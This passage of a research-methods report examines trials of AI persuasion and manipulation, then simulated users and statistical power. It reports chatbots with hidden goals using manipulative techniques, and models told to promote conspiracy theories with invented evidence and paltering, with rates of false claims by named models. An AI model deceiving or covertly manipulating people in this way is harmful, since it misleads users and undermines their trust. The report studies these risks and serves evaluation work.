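| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: agreed to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: stronger preference | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
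| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: stronger preference | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy, both chatbots did significantly better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, changing beliefs and getting people to agree to sign. On finance, both did significantly better than the cards on every outcome except requests for an adviser. On health, the chatbot with manipulative techniques changed more people's preferences than the cards did, and the chatbot without them strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did.

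The petition result isn't fully independent of the belief results. The researchers always offered a petition that matched the participant's final view, and they counted signatures for the side that the chatbot or cards had promoted. Anyone who switched to that side was therefore offered the petition that counted, so some of the extra signatures may follow automatically from the changed beliefs.

### What the slanted cards do to the estimate

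Comparing the chatbot with slanted cards understates its total effect if the cards also persuade people. Suppose 20% of people would change sides after reading about something unrelated, 35% after reading slanted cards and 50% after talking with the chatbot. The chatbot's effect is 30 percentage points, but comparing it with the cards gives only 15.

The cards also affect the comparison between topics. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective on finance and least effective on health. The odds that a person's preference grew stronger were 4.76 times as high with the manipulative chatbot as with the cards on finance, and 1.04 times as high on health (1 means no difference). But the cards strengthened the preferences of 58% of people on health and only 17% on finance. The chatbot strengthened more people's preferences on health (59%) than on finance (49%). The researchers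 acknowledge that the health cards may have been unusually convincing, perhaps because they looked like focus group reviews. Without a neutral group, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the chatbot and how much from the cards.

Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy studies, for example, Indians made more commitments to act, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons pool people across conditions, so Indians might have answered differently even without the chatbot. To test whether the chatbot affected them differently, researchers would have to compare its effect relative to the cards across countries.

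### Do manipulative techniques work?

The comparison between the two chatbots is more informative about manipulation, because both had a hidden goal but only one had instructions to manipulate. On policy, those instructions made manipulative techniques far more common but didn't significantly change any outcome. The share of people who changed sides was about 3 or 4 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 6. On finance, the instructions strengthened more preferences but didn't significantly change any other outcome. On health, they clearly increased the share of people who changed sides, from 41% to 55%.

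Even the health result doesn't show that the techniques worked. Participants rated the health chatbot as less knowledgeable and less helpful without the instructions than with them, so it may just have been a worse chatbot overall. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about health made it stick to the information it had received. They counted the techniques only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear how much more often the health chatbot used them with the instructions.

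Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity, how often a model uses manipulative techniques, separately from efficacy, how far people's beliefs or actions change. They use propensity as a proxy for harm in the process and efficacy as a proxy for harm in the outcome. They call efficacy "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" because some of the change may come from honest arguments in the same conversation.

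Particular techniques didn't predict success consistently either. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are weak correlations from a search through many combinations, and the chatbot may have turned to guilt because someone was already resisting its arguments. To measure the effect of appeals to guilt, researchers would have to randomly assign some chatbots to use them and others to avoid them.

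### Questions with known answers

Researchers can't say whether someone who changed her mind about rent caps is now closer to the truth. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem with a quiz of ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts. In the main experiment, 888 people took the quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who was paid for successful persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question.

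| Persuader's task | Followed Claude | Followed a human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 pp |
| Argue for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 pp |

Many people would have chosen the right answer anyway, so the gap between 88.6% and 45.7% is not strong evidence that the truth is more persuasive. If 65% of people answer correctly on their own, Claude raises the share who choose the answer it argues for by about 24 percentage points when that answer is right and about 11 when it is wrong, while a human arguing for the wrong answer adds almost nothing. The experiment therefore needed a group who took the quiz alone. Liu and colleagues found that people were more accurate than this group when Claude argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones.

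Claude's persuasiveness also declined over the course of the quiz, while the humans' did not, perhaps because people noticed that some of Claude's advice was bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well people adjust to an assistant that is always wrong. Students answered difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, getting about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the last one, it always disagreed with the student and was right about half the time.

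In the first experiment, with 123 students, the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. In the final conversation, 95% of students switched to the model's answer if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. No group reconsidered the question without advice, so Jones and colleagues used the students' confidence to calculate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The 61% is significantly higher, but the size of the effect depends on that calculation. The final conversation also used questions that students had felt unsure about, so the result is weak evidence about beliefs they hold firmly.

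Without feedback, students couldn't learn which assistants to trust. Across the experiments, a consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one. With feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. In the first experiment, the model was no better at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. Right answers had an advantage only among people who were already very confident, perhaps because they knew enough to spot a bad argument.

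Using questions with known answers helps researchers identify harmful outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the persuasion was fair. In one of these conversations, a human adviser convinced a student of the correct answer with mistaken reasoning. An adviser could also do this deliberately by inventing a statistic to support a true conclusion.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant misleading the participant.

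| Chatbot | Effect of arguing for the theory | Effect of arguing against it | False claims, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% / 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, which allowed the chatbot to invent evidence, the chatbot raised belief in one group about as much as it lowered belief in the other. The experiments had no neutral control group, because earlier trials of this kind had found almost no change in people who discussed something unrelated. Random assignment therefore supports the total gap between the two groups, about 26 points in the first experiment, more firmly than it supports the size of the rise or the fall alone.

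On average, then, people were no harder to mislead than to inform, but arguments against a theory produced more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard them moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favor.

Telling the model to use only truthful arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds, partly because the model argued for the theory in only 85% of those conversations. In the others, it often began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. But when the model did as the researchers asked, the effect was still 64% of what it had been without the instruction. This comparison is between separately recruited groups, so it is less reliable than the comparison within each experiment.

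Costello and colleagues describe the remaining effect as paltering, the use of true statements to give a false impression. For example, a chatbot can mention that an official destroyed some files without adding that the office destroyed all files of that age. Such statements would pass a fact-check even though the conclusion they suggest is false. Counting false claims can miss this kind of manipulation, and it can also find false claims in arguments for a true conclusion. GPT-4o without safeguards made false claims 11.8% of the time when it argued against theories that were nearly all false.

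Arguing against the false theory did have a larger effect than arguing for it on what people said they would post online. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The proportion who said they would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after arguments against it, and rose by at most about 9 points, depending on the model, after arguments for it. People may be more careful about claims they make in public, so estimates of how much harm a misleading chatbot does can depend on whether the experiment measures private belief or public statements.

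### Can participants tell?

The evidence suggests that people mostly can't recognize manipulation, so researchers can't rely on asking them about it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense of being lied to was barely related to the share of claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion.

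Ratings in the other trials show a similar pattern. In the Google DeepMind policy studies, participants rated how balanced and objective the chatbot was on a five-point scale. The average was 3.5 when it was instructed to manipulate them and 3.7 when it wasn't. In the first conspiracy experiment, people found the chatbot about equally unbiased whichever side it took, and they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the conspiracy theory.

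People do better when they learn the correct answers, but they still struggle to judge intent. Students in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues knew that the consistently wrong assistant had often been wrong. They rated the likelihood that it had made mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9. If manipulation requires an intention to mislead, these students had recognized that the advice was bad but had not determined whether it was manipulation.

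### Do people still endorse the change afterwards?

Another way to test for manipulation is to tell people about the chatbot's hidden aim and see whether they keep their new belief. Someone persuaded by good reasons should still find them good after she learns that, say, a tenants' group paid for the chatbot. If she drops the belief as soon as she finds out, it probably depended on her not knowing who paid.

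An October 2026 study by Smith and colleagues comes close to this test. In it, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an ordinary chat window, and others used DISARM, an interface that labels manipulative messages, highlights the wording, explains how it might influence the reader and names the hidden incentive. People who used DISARM moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective. They also considered the advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical. In interviews about an earlier version, one person recalled "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

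This reduction is larger than those from the general warnings in earlier trials, which is plausible because DISARM points to particular sentences. But the labels appeared during the conversation, so the result mixes two effects. Some people may have formed a belief and then withdrawn their endorsement of it when they learned about the incentive, while others may have resisted from then on and never formed the belief, so they had no endorsement to withdraw.

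Like the earlier warnings, the labels may have made people more resistant without making them better judges of arguments. Every participant talked with a chatbot that had a harmful aim, so rejecting everything it wrote would have worked as well as careful judgment. Smith and colleagues warn that a poorly designed disclosure could encourage indiscriminate distrust.

Costello and colleagues revealed the deception after participants had rated their new belief. People who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory read that the AI might have used false information, then talked with a second chatbot that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. But the rebuttal alone could have produced this drop, since similar conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories without any prior deception. The experiment therefore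 shows that the researchers could correct the belief, but not whether people would have given it up after learning only about the AI's aim.

A cleaner test would include an honest persuader and randomize who receives the disclosure after the conversation. Suppose that two chatbots each raise support for rent caps by 12 points, one with accurate evidence and the other with invented evictions. The researchers then tell a random half of each group about their chatbot's aim and methods, without discussing rent caps again. If the effect falls to 9 points for the honest chatbot and 4 points for the dishonest one, 3 points of each drop could be a general reaction to learning that someone had an agenda. The dishonest chatbot's further 5-point drop would be a better measure of how much its effect depended on concealment.

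Even this test could give the wrong answer about a particular person. She might reject a good argument because she dislikes whoever paid for it. She might also keep a belief that began with a lie, because she has since found other reasons for it or forgotten where it came from. If a chatbot was designed to make a lonely user dependent on it and succeeded, the user may still sincerely endorse the relationship after learning this. Endorsement after disclosure is useful evidence about whether influence depended on concealment, but it can't show on its own that the influence was fair.

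### What a model would do unprompted

In all these trials, the researchers gave the AI its goal. Jones and colleagues explicitly allowed their model to produce false information, as Costello and colleagues did in three of their four experiments. Such trials measure what a model can do when someone tells it to persuade or mislead. The results are relevant if the worry is that a scammer or a campaign will write the instructions, but they don't show how often the same model would mislead people in ordinary use.

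Models also differ in whether they follow such instructions. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues told four models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence:

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
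| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and people believed the theory less afterwards. This is evidence of how GPT-5.2 responds to one harmful request, but it doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if someone got around its refusal, or whether it ever misleads people when nobody asks it to.

Akbulut and colleagues came somewhat closer to unprompted behavior with their non-explicit condition, which they say measures the model's more intrinsic tendency to manipulate. The model had no instructions to manipulate in this condition, but it still had a hidden goal. For a baseline, they had a second AI play the participant and told the model only to help the participant reach a decision. Manipulative techniques appeared in 1.9% of the model's responses, compared with 22.3% when it had a hidden goal and 64.5% when it also had instructions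 to manipulate.

The 1.9% figure is uncertain because an AI judge identified the techniques. If the judge wrongly flags 2 in every 100 harmless responses, its errors alone could account for the whole figure. The harmless conversations also covered only a few policy questions, and a model might behave differently with someone who is about to cancel a subscription or end a long conversation.

To estimate the harm from unprompted manipulation, researchers would need to know how often it happens in ordinary use and how much it changes people's beliefs when it does. If a model attempts manipulation in one conversation in a thousand, and each attempt shifts the person's belief by 10 points, the average effect is 0.01 points per conversation. But 100 million conversations would include 100,000 attempts. A trial that tells the model what to persuade people of can help estimate the effect of each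 attempt, provided that the model would use similar methods unprompted. Researchers have to measure the frequency in ordinary conversations, where nobody has given the model that instruction.

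## Can simulated users or transcript ratings replace human trials?

Simulated users and transcript ratings can't yet replace human trials. They can help researchers choose which chatbots or instructions to test on people, but they are much less reliable for estimating how much people's beliefs will change.

Researchers want substitutes because human trials are slow and expensive. The *Levers* study needed almost 77,000 people, and Kalla's trial took eight weeks. Companies often replace a model before researchers can publish a trial of it. Ethics also limits what trials can cover. Shen and colleagues kept self-harm, illegal activity and severe coercion out of their study of hidden aims, so they acknowledge that it may underestimate manipulation when the stakes are higher.

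One substitute is a simulated user, a language model told to play a person. Another is a model that reads a transcript and rates how manipulative or persuasive the chatbot was. A third reads the transcript and predicts the person's final rating.

Some researchers use these substitutes without checking them. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), a thesis, used simulated skeptics because its author had no time for a large human trial. It calls them valid stand-ins because language models learn from human writing, but treats testing that claim as outside its scope.

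Simulated users need less validation if researchers only want to know what a chatbot writes. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations, starting from 40 Reddit posts, to see which persuasive techniques models use when not asked to persuade. But a chatbot's replies depend on what the user types. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on practical tasks and found the simulated users too cooperative and too rarely frustrated or unclear. A chatbot that presses harder when someone objects might therefore seem gentler with simulated users.

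### How to validate a substitute

Suppose researchers want to use simulated users in future rent-cap trials. They first run a human trial with several versions of the chatbot and a neutral control group, and estimate each version's effect. They then repeat every condition, including the neutral one, with simulated users whose underlying model has not seen the results. Finally, they compare the direction, size and ranking of the effects. Two simulators might give these results, in points:

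| Chatbot's method | Effect on people | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 9 | 18 | 7 |
| Stories | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Moral appeals | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose simulator A ranks persuasion methods correctly but doubles every effect, while simulator B estimates effect sizes more accurately but misidentifies the most persuasive method. Researchers choosing a method to test would prefer A. They could also halve its estimates if they had evidence that this correction works for new methods, tested on conditions they had not used to derive it.

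The human results are also uncertain. If chance accounts for half of the variation in measured effects between conditions, even a simulator that predicted the true effects perfectly would produce predictions that correlate with the measured effects at only about 0.71 (√0.5).

The largest comparisons so far involve survey experiments, which mostly used short texts instead of conversations. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate American participants in 70 experiments that originally involved 119,330 people. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, at 0.85 in an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. The correlation remained high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just repeating published results.

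GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. He also reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

Simulations can also find effects where human trials found none. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of simulated and human results across 156 experiments in psychology and management. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A significant effect among simulated users is therefore weak evidence that people would respond.

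Accuracy also depends on the subject. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments, but lower accuracy on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues made simulations of unseen studies more accurate by training models on 2.9 million human answers from 210 experiments.

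### Predicting belief change from a transcript

Shen and colleagues tested whether models could predict the belief changes in their 1,035 conversations between people and GPT-4o. Each model received the transcript, the statement that the participant had rated and the first rating, then predicted the final rating on the 0–100 scale. The researchers subtracted the first rating to get a predicted change:

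| Model | Correlation with the real change | Typical error (points) | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | −0.1 |

The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight. The real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have given a typical error of about 22 points. GPT-4o's error was only about a tenth lower, and Llama's was barely lower.

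On average, GPT-4o's predictions were slightly too low on the scale, while those of Gemini and Llama were too high. Shen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o underestimates how much people's beliefs change. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a prediction that is too low exaggerates the change for someone whose rating fell.

Adding each participant's demographics and personality scores improved DeepSeek's correlation to 0.42 but made little difference to the other three.

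Ratings of manipulation did much worse. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score every conversation, using prompts from four earlier systems for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Only one of the nine resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, and that correlation was 0.14. The manipulation detectors may still detect manipulation accurately, since an attempt to manipulate someone can fail to change their beliefs.

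Human raters aren't an easy alternative. Two trained readers labelled the tactics in 98 messages from these conversations and chose the same label only 55% of the time.

### Simulated people who are too easy to persuade

Moore and colleagues' belief-tracing study compared human participants with three kinds of simulated person. The first was an ordinary language model playing a participant. The second was the same kind of model with a description of how the person's beliefs fitted together. The third tracked those beliefs with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities.

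For example, the network for the claim that social media makes people stupid might include a belief that short videos reduce attention spans. A language model splits each message from the persuader into separate arguments and identifies which beliefs each argument supports or undermines. The software then adjusts the probabilities, and a language model writes a reply that fits them.

GPT-5.4 then read 50 conversations of each kind and rated how human the participant seemed, from 0 to 100. The Bayesian version averaged 81, real people 80, and the two ordinary simulators about 64. These ratings measure resemblance to people as judged by a language model, so they don't show that the Bayesian version would respond to a new persuader as people do.

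Moore and colleagues also tested the simulators with a persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. The ordinary simulator moved about 8 points further than it did with GPT-5, and the simulator with the description of beliefs moved about 10 points further. The Bayesian simulator moved 7 points less. The human participants had talked only with GPT-5, so the test assumes that people would find bare repetition less persuasive than real arguments, which seems safe.

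The ordinary simulators also responded unevenly to arguments for and against the same claim. When the one given a description of beliefs started at 1 out of 100 in support for restoring voting rights to felons, it rose to 93 after GPT-5 argued in favor. When it started at 99 and GPT-5 argued against, it stayed at 99.

The choice of simulator also changed which persuader looked best when Moore and colleagues ranked five recent models and the repeating persuader. Repetition came first with one ordinary simulator, second with the other and last with the Bayesian version. A company that tested its chatbot only on an ordinary simulator could conclude that repeating a sentence persuades people better than arguing. The Bayesian ranking is more plausible, but the researchers did not test these six persuaders on people, so nobody knows whether it is right.

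Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models against real decisions from r/ChangeMyView, using 3,016 pairs of replies in which one had earned a delta from the original poster and the other had not. The models played the poster and judged whether each reply would change their view. They were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some models accepted too many arguments and others rejected too many. The models agreed with one another more than with the posters, so combining their votes would probably not help much. Posters were more likely to award a delta to replies that introduced new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. But deltas are an imperfect standard, because a poster may never have read a reply that didn't earn one, or may have changed her mind without awarding one.

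### Matching changes without matching the effect

A substitute for a human trial can correctly predict how much people's ratings change and still misestimate the AI's effect, because some of that change would have happened without the AI. In the original rent-cap trial, ratings rose 12 points in the AI group and 3 points in the control group, so the estimated effect was 9 points. A model that correctly predicts the 12-point rise must also predict the 3-point rise to get that estimate right.

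Suppose a simple formula predicts that everyone will move a fifth of the way towards 50, because people who gave an extreme rating by mistake tend to correct it. Someone who starts at 20 would end at 26, and someone who starts at 80 would end at 74. These predictions might correlate well with real changes, both among people who talk to the persuasive chatbot and among those who don't. But the formula predicts the same change whether or not a person talks to the chatbot, so it implies that the chatbot has no effect.

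If an error is the predicted rating minus the real one, then

error in the estimated effect = average error in the AI group − average error in the control group

If simulated ratings are 5 points too high in both the persuasion group and the neutral-chat group, the errors cancel. If they are 5 points too high in the persuasion group and 1 point too high in the other, the simulation overstates the effect by 4 points.

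Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate that was off by about 30%, with 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This happened because the labeling errors were related to the variable being studied.

In the prediction task, Llama overpredicted belief change more when the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim than when it had a helpful one, so its predictions would misstate the difference between the two groups. Correlations across all 1,035 people can't reveal this error. A better test would compare the predicted difference between the groups with the real one.

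In another example, Moore and colleagues compared each simulator's beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar positions. The average error was 14.3 points for the Bayesian version and 14.5 for both ordinary simulators. Predicting one person's beliefs from those of similar people gave an error of 15.1 points. By this measure, the ordinary simulators matched people's beliefs as well as other people did, yet they were the ones whose beliefs changed so much in response to repetition. The comparison covered only one claim and 76 people, so it could also have missed real differences between the simulators.

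### From open arguments to hidden influence

A substitute for human trials that works for open persuasion may fail when the influence is hidden. In the *Levers* trials, conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, so a model might predict belief change reasonably well by counting claims. But a chatbot secretly promoting a book can influence a shopper by leaving out the book's faults, and a model given only the transcript may not detect the omission.

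A simulated user may also be more suspicious than the real person. Shen and colleagues told their models to predict how far a conversation would shift someone's belief, which gave the models, unlike the participants, a reason to look for persuasion. Such instructions can affect the predictions. When Chen, Chen and Li asked models to judge the Reddit replies as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all eight predicted fewer changes of mind.

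The results from Shen and colleagues are weak evidence of this problem. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate, with a correlation of 0.54, when the chatbot had a harmful aim and personal information about the user. All four models did worst when the chatbot had personal information and a helpful aim, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. The researchers suggest that belief change is easier to predict when the persuasion is more obvious. But each group had only about 170 people, and for three of the four models the size of the errors did not differ significantly between groups.

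Simulations of single conversations also leave out how often a subject comes up. A simulated user told to discuss rent caps always will, but many people in Kalla's trial may never have mentioned the policy in question.

New models create a similar difficulty, because researchers want to use substitutes to test a chatbot as soon as it appears but can only validate them on older chatbots. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which examines models built to imitate particular people, acknowledges that matching past experiments doesn't show that these "digital twins" will predict the effects of future ones.

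The reward model in the *Levers* study is an encouraging exception. Using it to pick chatbots' replies made the chatbots more persuasive to new participants, so it worked for ranking replies, at least in open political arguments. But training it took more than 56,000 human conversations.

### Combining simulations with human data

Researchers can also use simulations to make a human trial more precise. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) recommend adding model predictions to randomized experiments while keeping the human participants.

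Suppose researchers simulate 10,000 people and estimate that a chatbot has an effect of 18 points. They also run a randomized trial with 500 real people and simulate those same 500. The effect is 9 points among the real people and 17 among their simulated copies, so the simulation is 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 from 18 gives a corrected estimate of 10. Because the correction comes from a randomized human trial, a poor simulation doesn't bias the estimate, though the estimate may be no more precise than one from the trial alone.

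The better a simulation predicts individual answers, the fewer human participants a trial needs. If the predictions have a correlation of r with people's answers, an unlimited number of simulated people could at best reduce the number of human participants to 1 − r² times the original number for the same precision. At GPT-4o's correlation of 0.46, that would be about 21% fewer participants. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because researchers already use participants' first ratings to make estimates more precise, and a simulation helps only if it predicts something those ratings don't.

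*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* points out that the cost of a simulation also includes any human data that researchers use to choose or adjust it. The paper recommends collecting new human answers whenever researchers apply a correction in a new setting. For example, an 8-point correction from a trial of open arguments for rent caps might be far too large or too small for a chatbot that slips the same arguments into budgeting advice.

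## What does a finding of no effect rule out?

A finding of no effect rules out effects too large for the experiment to have missed, among people and in conditions like those the researchers tested. It doesn't show that the AI changed nobody's mind. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if an estimate at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero. A result can fail to meet that standard because the AI had no effect, or because the experiment had too few people to detect the AI's effect.

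In the Princeton audit before the 2026 midterms, turning on ChatGPT's memory moved its answers 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports a repeat of the audit with 167 users about a week after the election, in which the shift was 0.08 SD with a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The second result does not show that the slant had disappeared, because the two estimates are almost the same and the p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.01 to 0.17 SD for the second, which includes both zero and a slant larger than the first.

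### The smallest effect an experiment can detect

The standard error is the typical distance between an experiment's estimate and the true effect that arises by chance. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two averages, measured in SDs, is

SE = √(2/n)

If first ratings explain a share R² of the variance in final ratings, adjusting for them multiplies the standard error by √(1 − R²). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

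Power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant result when there is a true effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To reach it, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 so that four estimates in five clear that bar. An effect of this size is the minimum detectable effect. The number of people needed in each group to detect an effect of d SDs is therefore about 15.7 × (1 − R²)/d²:

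| Effect to detect | People per group, no adjustment | People per group, R² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | 120 | 60 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 6,800 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,200 | 19,600 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

Experiments often measure several outcomes, and some effects may be too small to detect reliably. *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*, a Spanish-language news report in iProfesional, describes a trial in which 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. The researchers had planned for effects of at least 0.3. They found slightly less loneliness in the 14-day group (−0.10, p = 0.03) but no significant change in daily working time (−0.045, p = 0.576). The second p-value implies a 95% interval of about −0.20 to 0.11, so if both figures are on the same scale, the effect on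 working time could be twice as large as the effect on loneliness.

### What the eight-week trial could have missed

Kalla's abstract gives no interval for the stealth effect of 0.034 SD, but the number of participants allows a rough calculation. Three equal groups would have had about 1,053 people each. The result then depends on how well first ratings predict final ones:

| Variance explained by first ratings | 95% interval for the stealth effect | Minimum detectable effect |
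|---|---|---|
| None | −0.051 to 0.119 SD | 0.122 SD |
| 50% | −0.026 to 0.094 SD | 0.086 SD |
| 88% | 0.004 to 0.064 SD | 0.042 SD |

The 88% comes from ratings taken minutes apart in *The AI's Poker Face*. Ratings taken eight weeks apart probably correlate less, so the middle row is a more reasonable guess. Under that assumption, if the true effect were 0.034 SD, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in five. Dropout would reduce that chance further.

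The upper end of the middle interval, 0.094 SD, is about 3 points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 30, and roughly a quarter of the 0.36 SD effect of one open conversation. The trial is therefore good evidence that the stealth chatbot moved people much less than the open conversation did, but it doesn't rule out a shift of 2 or 3 points.

### Testing whether an effect is small

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that an effect is small. They choose a bound, δ (delta), before seeing the results, then test whether the data are inconsistent with an effect of δ or more in either direction. In the usual version, the result passes if the 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% because the method runs two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% chance of error.

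If the true effect is zero, an experiment needs about 17.1/δ² people per group for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with bounds of ±δ standard deviations (SD). That is about 1,700 people per group for a bound of 0.1 SD and 43,000 for 0.02 SD. Adjusting for participants' first ratings would halve both numbers if those ratings explained half the variance in the final ratings.

With the same assumption about first ratings, the 90% interval for Kalla's stealth effect runs from −0.017 to 0.085 SD. The effect would pass an equivalence test with a bound of 0.1 SD but not one with a bound of 0.05 SD. If first ratings explained 88% of the variance, the effect would pass at 0.1 SD and also differ significantly from zero, so passing the test does not rule out a real effect smaller than the bound.

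Two results that are both "not significant" can support very different conclusions. When Hackenburg and colleagues coached elite debaters, their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5. When the researchers slowed the AI down, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. With a bound of 2 points, the second result passes an equivalence test, because its 90% interval runs from about −1.4 to 1.4. The coaching result fails, because its 90% interval extends to about 2.3. So the slowed AI and the debaters were probably within 2 points of each other, while coaching may have helped by more than half of the 4.1-point lead that the unrestricted AI still had. (The 2-point bound is only an illustration, chosen after the results were known.)

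*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* better supports a finding of no meaningful effect, because its bound for what counts as meaningful was registered in advance.

*Just the Facts* uses a Bayesian method instead. In one version of its experiment on conspiracy beliefs, the researchers presented the conversation as a debate. The effect differed from that of the standard version by 0.65 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 4.9. The Bayes factor was 8.75 in favor of no difference, so the data were 8.75 times as probable if the debate framing changed nothing as under the alternative the researchers had specified. This ratio depends on the alternative, and if the alternative includes implausibly large effects, the Bayes factor can favor no difference even when there is a small one.

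The researchers also calculated a probability of at least 97% that the debate version kept half or more of the standard chatbot's effect. This figure is easier to interpret because it refers to a specific effect size, but they had not planned the calculation in advance.

Researchers cannot prove that an effect is exactly zero, whatever their method or sample size. The number of people needed grows without limit as the bound approaches zero. Shrinking the bound to 0.001 SD would take about 17 million people in each group, and a true effect of 0.0005 SD would still be possible.

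### How small is small enough?

A statistician can calculate how many participants a study needs to rule out effects above a given bound, but choosing the bound requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Political advertising is a useful comparison because its effects are small but can still matter a great deal in a close race. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* gives a realistic estimate of its effect on vote choice as less than one percentage point. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* cites an average effect on opinions of a candidate of 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points out of 100.

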